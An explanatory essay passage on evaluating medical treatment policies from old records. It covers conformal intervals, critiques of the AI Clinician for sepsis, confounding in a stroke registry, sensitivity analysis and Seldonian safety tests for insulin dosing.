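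They tested this on an inventory problem, in which a shopkeeper with room for ten items decides each day how many to order. Both policies were known and closely related. The behaviour policy ordered at random 40 per cent of the time and the target policy between 15 and 65 per cent, and both otherwise followed the best available policy. Even so, when the target policy orders at random 15 per cent of the time, the product of ratios can reach about 450 over 20 days and about 200,000 over 40. At 20 days, the direct adaptation of the earlier method kept its coverage at 90 per cent, but its intervals were too long. Its error measure keeps the interval centred on what the old policy would have earned, so the interval has to grow in both directions to follow a shift in one. Setting separate thresholds for the two ends gave shorter intervals without loss of coverage. An importance-sampling method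 without a conformal correction lost coverage as the policies diverged, much faster at 40 days than at 20.

#### No fixed end

Some policies, such as one that manages a chronic illness, have no last step. Their outcomes are usually measured as a discounted sum of rewards, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a fixed fraction, such as 0.8. No record contains the full sum, because every record ends. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (October 2025), Gan, Lu and colleagues proposed a way to calibrate intervals for this sum.

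The method adds a few observed rewards, say five, to a random draw from a learned model of the rest of the return, and calls the sum a pseudo-return. Because the pseudo-return uses only five recorded actions, its importance weight is the product of five action ratios and a factor for differences in the starting state, however long the treatment lasts. The method draws calibration cases at random from all the recorded steps, with probabilities proportional to their weights, computes the errors of the pseudo-returns, and sets the threshold in the usual way. In the experiments, it repeats this 50 times and combines the intervals.

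The guarantee is weaker, however. It holds only as the calibration data grow without limit, and two terms reduce the guaranteed coverage. The first is the familiar half of the average error in the weights. The second comes from the learned model of the later rewards, and it shrinks as the number of observed steps, k, increases, because discounting makes the modelled rewards matter less. But more observed steps also mean more ratios to multiply, so the first term tends to grow. Gan and colleagues give no rule for choosing k and suggest trying several values to see whether the intervals are stable.

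The second deduction can be large. It is the square root of 2 × L × γᵏ × W, where L is the highest value that the probability density of the return can take, γ is the discount factor, k is the number of observed steps, and W is the expected error of the learned return distribution in the worst state. In the simplest experiment, γ is 0.8 and L is at most 0.24. If W were 0.1, which is small compared with the returns' standard deviation of at least 1.7, the guarantee would lose up to 20 percentage points with one observed step and up to 13 with five.

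Measured coverage was much better than that. In two simulated problems with 200 to 400 records of 30 steps each, the intervals covered close to 90 per cent of returns for every k from 1 to 5, and they grew longer as k increased. Quantiles taken directly from the learned model covered too few returns. But the policy shifts were small. In the simplest problem, the chance of moving from one state to the other went from 0.4 to 0.5, and the chance of moving back went from 0.8 to 0.7. On Mountain Car, a standard control task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, the behaviour policy took the trained policy's action 30 per cent of the time and the target policy took it 20 per cent of the time, with random actions otherwise. A hospital that wants to replace its doctors' habits with a substantially different policy would be making a much larger change.

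## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

The best-known attempt to use old hospital records to improve on doctors' treatment decisions is the AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis, in which an infection makes the body's organs fail. Doctors in intensive care give these patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but differ widely in how much of each they give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) concluded that the policy's value was on average reliably higher than the doctors'. Wighton announced the work for Imperial College London in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that such systems could cut mortality from around 13 per cent to around 5 per cent.

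Komorowski and colleagues trained the policy on 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston hospital. They took up to 72 hours of each patient's records, split them into four-hour steps, and used 48 variables to assign each step to one of 750 patient states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and computed the actions that would maximise a score of +100 for a survivor and −100 for a death.

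Komorowski and colleagues estimated the policy's value with weighted importance sampling, here an average of patients' outcomes weighted by the product of each patient's action ratios over the whole stay. They built 500 versions of the policy, kept the one with the highest 95 per cent lower bound, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals. The median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. They measured the spread with the bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on many random resamples of the same records. The middle half of the estimates ran from 84.3 to 87.7 for the policy and from 54.7 to 58.8 for the doctors. These ranges have no finite-sample guarantee and, as Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge, may be biased.

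A rough calculation suggests that the estimate of 84.5 is too high. Each step of delay takes 1 per cent off the score, so a patient with the full 18 steps of records scores about +84 for surviving and −84 for dying. The death rate in the test hospitals was 16.4 per cent, which gives an average of about 57, in line with the estimate for the doctors. An average of 84.5 would mean that almost nobody with sepsis died. The calculation is approximate because patients with shorter records score a little higher, but better doses of two treatments could hardly save nearly everyone. More likely, a few survivors carried most of the weight in the estimate.

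The paper's other evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's suggestions. Vasopressor doses matched 58 per cent of the time. But patients received no vasopressors 83 per cent of the time, and the policy would have given none 70 per cent of the time, so both doses must have been zero at least 53 per cent of the time. Most of the matches therefore came from periods when patients seemed well enough to do without the drug, and low mortality among such patients does not show that the policy's advice is good.

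### What the critics found

Jeter and colleagues criticised the four-hour steps in 2019 because they may miss rapid changes in a patient's condition, according to Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. The AI Clinician's developers replied the same year with further details of their method (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*). Nearly all later work kept the four-hour steps. When Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, the results depended on how they trained the policy, but the best and most stable policies used steps of one or two hours. The drawback of shorter steps is that each patient's weight becomes a product of up to 72 ratios instead of 18.

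A more serious objection is that the evaluation method can give a terrible policy a high score. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* gives the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients, so these patients' records don't match the policy and get weights close to zero. Most of the deaths then barely count in the average, and the policy scores well because the remaining patients were never in much danger.

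The bounds also depend on the model of the doctors' behaviour, since nobody knows the true probabilities with which doctors chose each dose. To test this, Komorowski and colleagues held the AI policy fixed and estimated those probabilities from 500 different groupings of the patient data. The policy's lower bound was above the doctors' upper bound for only 66.4 per cent of the groupings.

### How many patients does an estimate rest on?

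The usual warning sign for a weighted average is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information as the weighted data. For weights w₁ to wₙ, it is

ESS = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

Five patients with weights of 1 each have an effective sample size of 25/5 = 5. Raising one patient's weight to 6 lowers the effective sample size to 100/40 = 2.5. Raising that weight to 96 lowers it to 10,000/9,220, or about 1.1, and the other four patients hardly affect the estimate.

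A low effective sample size is a reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one does not show that the estimate is reliable. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill and 20 are critically ill. The doctors treated all 20 critically ill patients, whereas the new policy would treat none of them but would make the same decisions as the doctors for the other 80. The mild cases then have weights of 1 and the critical cases have weights of 0. The effective sample size is 80, even though the records contain no information about how the critically ill patients would fare without treatment.

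Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report how small the number can get in sepsis. In their policy, a language model trained to imitate doctors proposes eight doses, and a second model trained on patients' outcomes chooses among them. They tested the policy on 500 patients from the Boston records, with a score between −1 and +1, and estimated the values in two ways. Fitted Q evaluation trains a regression model to predict the outcome under the target policy, one step at a time. The doubly robust estimate starts from that prediction and corrects it using the model's weighted errors on real patients.

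| Policy | Effective sample size | Weight on one patient | Doubly robust value (95% interval) | Fitted Q value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (estimated) | 500 | 0.2% | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 |
| Random doses | 1.0 | 99% | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | 0.395 |
| Neural network in the style of the AI Clinician | 1.0 | over 99% | −0.517 (−0.695 to 1.105) | 0.646 |
| Untrained language model | 2.1 | 63% | 0.181 (−0.281 to 1.013) | 0.308 |
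| Full system | 1.9 | 67% | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 |

The estimate for random doses is below −1, the worst score any policy could have. Only the doctors' own policy has an effective sample size of 500, the full number of patients, because its ratios are all 1 by definition. Even a network that Pei and colleagues trained purely to imitate the doctors had an effective sample size of 2.5, because small disagreements multiply over the roughly ten decisions made for each patient.

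The full system's estimated advantage over the doctors was 0.214, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.091 to 0.300. That interval is suspiciously narrow for an effective sample size of about two patients. The bootstrap only resamples the same 500 patients, so it cannot show how the estimate would change if a different patient carried two thirds of the weight. Pei and colleagues also held the fitted models fixed in every resample, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from training them. They acknowledge the low effective sample sizes and the possible influence of unmeasured clinical factors.

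They then tested the approach on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, blending each policy with the doctors' behaviour until the effective sample size was at least about a tenth of the number of patients used to check it. The estimated advantage was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, which includes zero. The two results are not directly comparable, since the Beijing patients were much sicker and the policy there chose only the vasopressor dose. Still, the gain was clear only in the earlier test, where the records could barely be used to test the policy.

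### An interval around the wrong quantity

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used a registry of 44,894 patients from 20 South Korean hospitals to look for better drug choices after a stroke caused by a blocked artery. The policy chose among six combinations of drugs that prevent clots and lower cholesterol, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward was based mainly on the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Despite the registry's size, importance weighting was useless here too, with an effective sample size of 0.21 per cent of the data, so Rhee relied on fitted Q evaluation.

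The learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069, with a 95 per cent interval that just excluded zero. With an extra penalty for patients who deteriorated in the first 72 hours, the gain rose to 0.0101 and its p-value fell to 0.0002. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability score from information recorded before treatment. Rhee subtracted this prediction from the actual score, so that the reward measured how much better or worse patients did than the model predicted.

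| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month disability | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 |
| Three-month disability, expected score subtracted | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 |
| Disability and early deterioration, expected values subtracted from both | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 |
| One-year disability | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 |
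| One-year disability, expected score subtracted | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 |

Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. Sicker patients tend to get more intensive treatment and have worse outcomes, and a model can wrongly attribute the effect of their illness to the drugs. Suppose half the patients have mild strokes and end with a score of 1, and half have severe strokes and end with a score of 4, whatever drug they take. Doctors give drug B to 80 per cent of the mild cases and 20 per cent of the severe ones, and drug A to the rest. Patients on B then average 1.6 and patients on A average 3.4. A model that cannot distinguish mild strokes from severe ones would predict an average of 1.6 if everyone took B, compared with the actual average of 2.5. Data from more patients would only narrow the interval around this false gain of 0.9. Subtracting each patient's expected score (1 or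 4) leaves zero in every case, which removes the false gain.

In the registry, however, the model had access to stroke severity. If it had adjusted for severity perfectly, the subtraction would not have changed the gain, because both policies treat the same patients and both averages would fall by the same amount. The change in the estimate therefore suggests that the adjustment was incomplete. But the change may have other causes, since the adjusted reward also dropped separate terms for death and for very good recovery, and the learned policy changed with the reward. The subtraction may also remove some real benefit. Rhee estimates that it removes at most 27 per cent, and correcting for that much would raise the adjusted gain from 0.0033 to about 0.0045.

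In a further experiment, Rhee adjusted the disability score but left the early-deterioration penalty unchanged, and the estimate fell from +0.0101 to −0.0065. This change to the reward moved the estimate by more than the entire claimed benefit, so the original interval was far too narrow as a range for the benefit to patients. The intervals also come from 15 evaluations that reuse the same patients, so they probably understate even the ordinary statistical uncertainty.

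The gain of 0.0101 had passed a common check for hidden confounding, the E-value. The E-value measures how strongly, as a risk ratio, an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. Rhee's E-value was 18.37, which looks very reassuring, but Rhee argues that the check did not detect the problem because the confounding came into the reward through severity, which was already in the records.

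That is a fair warning, but the E-value of 18.37 is doubtful. An E-value is normally computed from a risk ratio, RR, as RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). Rhee had no risk ratio, so it made one by dividing the gain by a standard error and taking the exponential, a conversion the paper describes as approximate and non-standard. The resulting E-value implies a risk ratio of 9.4. The gain amounted to about 0.06 points on the seven-level disability scale, so a ratio close to 1 would be more believable, and a ratio of 1.03 has an E-value of only 1.2. The high E-value mostly reflects a small p-value. The study is therefore better evidence that severity can distort a reward than that a properly computed E-value would have been misleading.

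### Widening the interval for what nobody wrote down

The stroke registry at least recorded severity. But doctors respond to things that never reach the records, such as a patient's colour or a relative's account of the past week. If these also affect the outcome, the records have unmeasured confounding, and no amount of such data will reveal how much. Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on the influence of unrecorded factors and widens the interval to cover every possibility within that limit.

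Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, do this for conformal prediction. Their limit, Γ, is the largest factor by which an unrecorded influence could multiply or divide the odds of treatment given the recorded features. (Taufiq and colleagues used the same letter for errors in an outcome model.) Suppose doctors gave the high dose to half of the patients with the profile of the 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure, so the recorded odds are 1:1. With Γ = 2, the real odds for any one of them could be between 1:2 and 2:1, a probability between one third and two thirds.

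To predict her outcome on the high dose, the analyst uses patients who received it and weights each by one over the probability of receiving it. Without hidden confounding, every weight would be 2. With Γ = 2, each weight lies between 1.5 and 3. For each possible threshold, the method assumes the worst case, giving the lowest weight to every error up to the threshold and the highest to every error above it and to the new patient. It then picks the smallest threshold at which the errors up to it still have 90 per cent of the total weight.

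With 19 such patients whose two largest errors are 9 and 14 mmHg, and a predicted fall of 12, the results are:

| Γ | Possible weights | Threshold | Interval for the fall in pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 mmHg | 3 to 21 mmHg |
| 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 14 mmHg | −2 to 26 mmHg |
| 3 | 1.33 to 4 | infinite | no limits |

At Γ = 2, the 18 smallest errors account for 27 of a total weight of 33, or 82 per cent. This is below the required 90 per cent, so the threshold moves up to the 19th error. At Γ = 3, even all 19 errors account for only 86 per cent, so the interval is infinite. With 999 patients, the threshold is the 900th smallest error at Γ = 1, the 948th at Γ = 2 and the 965th at Γ = 3. The interval is then finite at all three values, but at Γ = 2 and Γ = 3 it remains wider than the ordinary one however many patients the hospital adds.

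If the hidden confounding is within the stated limit Γ and the analyst knows the recorded treatment probabilities exactly, the interval has at least 90 per cent marginal coverage for any sample size. Estimating the probabilities weakens this guarantee. In simulations by Jin and colleagues with confounding nearly as harmful as Γ allowed, their intervals kept the intended coverage, but intervals that ignored the confounding did not.

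The same calculation can also show how much confounding would undo a conclusion. For each person, Jin and colleagues report the smallest Γ at which the interval for the treatment effect includes zero. They applied this to a programme meant to improve students' attitudes to learning. For 7.2 per cent of students the value was above 2, so the interval would still indicate a benefit even if a hidden factor as much as doubled or halved their odds of taking part.

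The guarantee is marginal, so it limits wrong declarations of benefit to 10 per cent of all students. Only 7.2 per cent received such a declaration, so the guarantee would hold even if every declaration were wrong. It therefore does not give 90 per cent confidence in each declaration. Jin and colleagues leave claims about a selected group to a separate paper.

#### A limit for a whole policy

A review board is more likely to ask how a policy would affect patients in general. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (Ek, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to this question. For each probability, such as 80 or 90 per cent, it computes a limit that the next patient's loss will stay below with at least that probability. It uses half of the records to bound the new patient's weight and the other half to find the limit. The limits form a curve covering the whole range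 of outcomes, and the analyst can draw a new curve for each value of Γ.

Ek and colleagues demonstrate their method on survey data from 1,107 Americans, with fish consumption as the action and mercury in the blood as the loss. The guidance level for women of child-bearing age is 8 micrograms per litre. If all women ate a lot of fish, the method could certify only that about 80 per cent would stay below that level, even with no hidden confounding, and only about 50 per cent at Γ = 3, although their average would be about 3.3. If all women ate little fish, the certified share was about 95 per cent for every Γ from 1 to 3. The case for eating little fish therefore does not depend on a precise judgement about the strength of hidden confounding.

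Some comparisons are less robust. In a data set of 747 premature or underweight infants, 139 of whom had received special care, outcomes were simulated. Giving every child the care had better limits at Γ = 1, but giving it to none did at Γ = 2. In another simulation, where the true Γ was 2, the limits held when the analyst assumed 2 or 3 and failed when she assumed 1. Assuming 3 made them too cautious, even with four times as much data.

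The data do not determine the right Γ. A practical check is to remove an important recorded variable, such as kidney function, and measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change. If they never change by more than a factor of 1.5, a board might reasonably consider Γ = 3 pessimistic, provided its clinicians cannot name an unrecorded factor that matters much more. The check is only a guide, because the hidden factor may be what doctors base their decisions on.

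Both methods deal with one decision per patient. If a hidden factor could double or halve the odds again at each of ten decisions, the ratio of the highest to the lowest possible weight in the blood-pressure example would grow from 2 to about 1,000. A worst-case interval for a sepsis policy would then be too wide to use. A larger Γ also doesn't help if the outcome poorly measures what the treatment is for. In the stroke study, the drugs were meant to prevent another stroke, but the reward mainly measured disability. When Rhee examined repeat strokes directly, none of the treatment comparisons showed a significant reduction.

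### What a review board could decide

Old records can justify rejecting a policy more easily than approving it. If the limit on harm is unacceptable at Γ = 1, the board can reject the policy without checking larger values of Γ, which only make the limit worse. An unacceptable limit does not prove that the policy is harmful. The fish result, for example, shows only that the data cannot rule out 20 per cent of women exceeding the mercury guideline. But a hospital can reasonably put the burden of proof on the new policy. An effective sample of one or two patients is also a good reason to reject a policy, whatever the interval.

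The natural next step for a policy that passes these checks is a trial, and the interval can help decide whether a trial is worthwhile and in which patients. After full adjustment, the upper end of Rhee's interval was a gain of 0.007, or about 0.04 points on the disability scale. If patients' scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points, a trial would need about 35,000 patients in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small, so testing the policy on all stroke patients would be a poor use of money. A separate analysis estimated that treatment effects were 4.6 times as large in severe strokes as in mild ones, and Rhee suggests a trial that examines patients by severity. The records are good enough to suggest such a trial, but not to justify changing prescriptions.

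None of these intervals apply to supervised use, in which the system recommends a dose and a doctor decides. They describe what would happen if the policy's choices were always carried out, but doctors would accept some recommendations and reject others. Pei and colleagues show a mock-up in which a reviewer cuts the recommended fluid from the highest level to the lowest non-zero one, and they note that their evaluation does not include such edits. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* also treats it as an open question whether doctors working with such a system do better than doctors alone.

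A hospital could first record the system's recommendations without showing them to anyone, and ask doctors to note their reasons whenever they chose a very different treatment. This would expose no patient to the policy, and it would add to the records some of the factors that Γ now accounts for. It would not show what happens when doctors follow the advice. Komorowski and colleagues called for prospective trials in 2018, and Pei and colleagues still require prospective evaluation before any clinical use of their system.

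## An insulin dosing rule that is released only if it passes a safety test

Philip Thomas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and his co-authors build a safety test into the training algorithm, whereas a review board that relies on old records judges a policy only after training. The algorithm looks for a better policy, tests it, and releases it only if it passes. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the current policy stays in use.

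*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) sets out the procedure. The user chooses a minimum acceptable value, often that of the current policy, and an error probability, such as 5 per cent. The algorithm puts a fifth of the records into a training set and the rest into a test set. It uses only the training set to pick a candidate, the policy with the highest estimated value among those it expects to pass the test. It then uses the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value, and releases the candidate if the bound is at least the minimum.

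A careless search cannot make this procedure unsafe, because a candidate that only looked good on the training set will probably fail the test. The test alone guarantees that the probability of releasing a policy whose true value is below the minimum is at most 5 per cent. This limit applies to the whole procedure, repeated on fresh data, and does not mean that 95 per cent of released policies are good. If 100 hospitals each tested a policy slightly worse than their current one, about five might release it, and all five releases would be mistakes.

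### A thousand cases

Suppose that outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the current policy scores 0.70, and the candidate's estimate from 1,000 test cases is 0.75. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the true average of n independent outcomes that lie in a range of width b, with error probability δ:

lower bound = estimate − b × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With b = 1, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the margin is √(2.996/2,000), or 0.039. The bound is 0.711, so the candidate passes.

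But the cases come from the old policy, so the algorithm has to multiply each outcome by its importance weight. If the weights can reach 10, the weighted outcomes lie between 0 and 10. The margin grows tenfold to 0.387, the bound drops to 0.363, and the candidate fails even though the estimate and the number of cases are the same. A margin of 0.05 requires about 60,000 cases with a range of 10, compared with about 600 with a range of 1.

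The example also treats the current policy's 0.70 as exact. If the hospital had estimated this figure from another 1,000 cases, it would need an upper bound on it too. If each bound is allowed a 2.5 per cent chance of error, the candidate's lower bound is 0.707 and the current policy's upper bound is 0.743, so the candidate fails the test even without importance weights.

When decisions follow one another, the range of possible weighted returns can become very large. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used 100,000 records of a 20-step version of Mountain Car, a control task with an underpowered car. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the maximum possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality therefore gave a lower bound of about minus 5.8 million on the expected return, which cannot be negative.

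Their remedy is to cap the weighted returns, in this case at about 100. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the real one. The margin then depends on the cap and the observed spread instead of the largest possible return. The new bound was 0.154. The algorithm chooses the cap using a separate twentieth of the records, because the proof requires a cap that does not depend on the data used to compute the bound. Capping still does not give a useful bound in the 1,000-case example. A cap of 10 already adds 0.086 to the margin, and a lower cap helps only if it lowers the average very little.

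Thomas and his co-authors also offer two approximate bounds, from Student's t-test and from the bootstrap, which are tighter but can be wrong more often than the user allowed. All three bounds depend on future cases behaving like past ones.

### The simulated patient

In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues extend the test from a policy's value to any harm that the user can measure. They call algorithms that use such a test Seldonian, or quasi-Seldonian if the bounds are approximate. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

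Their medical example is a bolus calculator, which tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over years. Too much can cause hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death. The calculator uses the formula

dose = (blood sugar − 108) / CF + carbohydrates / CR,

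with blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and carbohydrates in grams. CF and CR are settings that someone has to adjust for each patient. For a blood sugar of 158 and a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrates, settings of CF = 12.5 and CR = 10 give 4 + 6 = 10 units. In the experiment these settings were close to the best for the main simulated patient. Settings of CF = 10 and CR = 8.5 give 12.1 units, and they caused frequent hypoglycaemia.

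The researchers used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of pre-clinical animal trials. Their main simulated patient, adult#003, ate three meals a day of random size at random times. They assumed that a physician had specified a range for each setting, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and the calculator drew a new pair of values at random from these ranges every day. The algorithm could replace the ranges with one of 27 pairs of narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. A pair passed the safety test only if the data showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that the change would not increase a measure of low blood sugar. From the pairs that passed, the algorithm chose the one with the best predicted overall control of blood sugar.

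This version tested all 27 candidates on the same days, without splitting the data, and divided the permitted 5 per cent error among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the current policy. The bounds came from t-tests, so the algorithm was quasi-Seldonian.

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials comparing the Seldonian algorithm with a version that had no safety test. The version without the test often chose settings that increased low blood sugar, although its objective already penalised low blood sugar more heavily than high. It needed roughly 75 days of data before 95 per cent of its choices were safe. The Seldonian algorithm began to release new settings frequently at about the same point, so the test caused little delay. The Seldonian algorithm sometimes released new settings after one month and always did after about five months. None of its releases increased the measure of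 low blood sugar. Results were similar for all ten simulated adults, with 32 trials each, and error rates stayed well below 5 per cent.

The method needed so little data because the calculator drew its settings only once a day, which avoided the long product of action ratios that arose with the sepsis records. The estimate for a candidate was essentially an average over the days when the settings happened to fall within the candidate's ranges, about 19 days out of 75. The algorithm also used a rough model of the patient to reduce the noise. The settings that looked best under this model would have caused frequent hypoglycaemia, but this did no harm because the algorithm used the model only to correct for lucky and unlucky days.

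I would still be wary of the t-test here. Its lower bound tends to be too cautious when the rare extreme values are good ones, but for low blood sugar the rare extremes are bad days. A sample of 19 may contain none of them, which makes the settings look safer than they are. The simulations don't show this problem, perhaps because the error is divided among 28 bounds, so each must hold with 99.8 per cent confidence. The guarantee also doesn't cover the months before release, when the patient has to use varied settings, some of them dangerous, to collect the data.

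### What a refusal means

In another experiment, the researchers required that the algorithm not increase the time adult#003 spent with high blood sugar. It returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. They checked all 27 candidates and found that each would either increase that time or make overall control worse, so this result was correct. In the first experiment, the test covered only low blood sugar, and the released settings often increased the time with high blood sugar.

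UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* page gives two explanations for a refusal: the requirement may be impossible to meet, or there may be too little data for the required confidence. The refusal message alone doesn't show which applies, but the reader can often tell from the estimate and its margin. If the estimate is 0.75 with a margin of 0.387, the next step is to collect more data or try a candidate closer to current practice. An estimate of 0.60 with a margin of 0.039 suggests that a different policy is needed.

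Rejecting a good policy can harm patients. Suppose an outcome of 1 means that the patient recovers and 0 that the patient does not. If the candidate's true recovery rate is 75 per cent, about 50 more of every 1,000 patients would recover under it than under the current policy. With 1,000 unweighted test cases, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality rejects this candidate about 20 per cent of the time, and a candidate with a true rate of 72 per cent about 90 per cent of the time. The t-test would reject them about 3 and 59 per cent of the time, respectively. The Hoeffding test is stricter because its guarantee holds even for the worst distribution within the range. A candidate exactly as good as the current policy would pass it only about 0.4 per cent of the time, far less than the permitted 5 per cent.

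The value of this caution depends on how good the current policy is. The method also needs a current policy to fall back on, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be usable where a new decision must be made whatever the data show.

### Testing again on the same data

Adjusting a refused candidate and running the test again raises the chance of releasing a policy that is no better than the current one. If a team tests 20 such policies, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The team would then release that policy as certified at 95 per cent confidence. If the team reuses the test set, a later candidate may also pass because it has been adjusted to fit those particular records.

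"High Confidence Policy Improvement" (2015) stated that the chance of a mistake over k repeated runs was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to kδ, or 1 if that is smaller. If a clinic repeats a test with δ set at 5 per cent every month for a year, the chance of at least one bad release is therefore at most 60 per cent.

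The clinic can set aside fresh data for each test, or decide the number of tests in advance and divide the error among them, as in the insulin experiment. The margin grows slowly with the number of tests, but dividing the error can still change the result. In the 1,000-case example, dividing 5 per cent among 28 bounds raises the margin from 0.039 to 0.056. The lower bound drops to 0.694, so the candidate fails.

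### An average over patients or days

Like the uneven blood-pressure policy, a candidate dosing rule can pass the safety test on its average outcome and still harm one patient in ten. The test result does not identify those patients.

The insulin experiment avoids this problem because all the data come from the person the guarantee concerns. But the guarantee still covers an average, taken over days instead of patients. The measure squares the distance below 108 mg/dL, so a minute at 48 counts 2.25 times as much as a minute at 68. Enough improvement in mild episodes can therefore offset a new severe one. The user could instead count only days with a severe episode, but if these occur once in 100 days, five months of records will contain one or two, which is too few to show whether a new setting would double the rate.

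### Getting a narrower interval

Most later work seeks a tighter bound from the same records. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Jiang and Li tested the doubly robust estimate, which corrects a model's predictions with weighted errors. On Mountain Car, it gave much larger improvements than plain importance sampling, which could not be used to accept policies far from the current one. However, their rule picks the candidate with the highest approximate bound on one test set, which brings back the problem of repeated tests.

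Other methods avoid importance weights. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) fits models of the environment to resampled data and uses the spread of their predictions. This method needed far less data than importance sampling on two test problems, but its bounds are only approximate. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) considers functions that predict the future reward from each situation and action. It discards those that conflict too strongly with the recorded transitions and reports the lowest and highest policy values among the rest. It searches only functions of limited complexity, so the interval may miss the policy's true value if the real function is more complex.

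*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) adds synthetic data, meaning cases simulated by a model fitted to the records. Its method for estimating a policy's average value, DR-PPI, takes the average simulated outcome under the new policy and adds the average difference between real, reweighted outcomes and simulated ones from the same starting points. If the average simulated outcome is 0.80 and the reweighted real outcomes average 0.05 lower than their simulated counterparts, the estimate is 0.75. The margin includes the spread of these differences, so a poor simulator makes the interval wider but does not shift it away from the true value.

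They compared this with plain importance sampling and with a naive method that treats the simulated cases as real. The table gives the widths of the 95 per cent intervals, using the bootstrap for the first two methods.

| Problem | True value | Importance sampling | Simulated cases treated as real | DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | −429 | 1,982 | 50 (misses the true value) | 1,918 |
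| Simulated sepsis | −0.56 | 1.48 | 0.007 (misses) | 1.19 |
| Simulated running robot | 1,976 | 272 | 142 (misses) | 282 |
| Potassium doses in hospital records | 0.746 | 1.09 | 0.007 (misses) | 1.19 |

The naive intervals are narrow and wrong, so a release rule that used one could approve a harmful policy with great confidence. DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value in 96 to 98 per cent of repeated runs, but they were narrower than those from importance sampling in only two of the four problems. In the sepsis simulator, an ordinary doubly robust interval without simulated cases was already only 1.23 wide. The gain from adding simulated cases is probably small because much of the spread comes from the importance weights on the real cases, which a simulator does not remove. With an interval about 1,900 wide around a value of −429, no modest improvement would pass the safety test.

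DR-PPI's guarantee holds only as the data grow without limit, and it does not account for the bias from clipping very large weights, which Mandyam and colleagues sometimes do. It also depends on knowing the old policy. In the inventory problem, the old policy chose each of 11 actions with equal probability, about 9 per cent. When the researchers assumed probabilities that were wrong by one percentage point for ten of the actions, coverage fell from 96 to 90 per cent.

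They recommend choosing between DR-PPI and importance sampling by taking whichever interval is narrower, and leave a rigorous criterion to future work. A safety test should not adopt that rule as it stands, because if each interval misses the true value 5 per cent of the time, the narrower of the two could miss it as much as 10 per cent of the time.

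## Limiting how far a new policy may depart from a safe one

A release-or-refuse test gives a hospital two options, the new policy or the old one. The hospital could instead start from the old policy and move towards the new one only as far as the data support. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to decide how far. The hospital needs a policy it already accepts as safe, records of how that policy's actions turned out, and a tolerance, which is the highest average loss it will accept.

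### The candidate that looks safest

Estimating every candidate policy's risk from the records and releasing the boldest one that seems to be within the tolerance fails as a method, even when each estimate is sound by itself.

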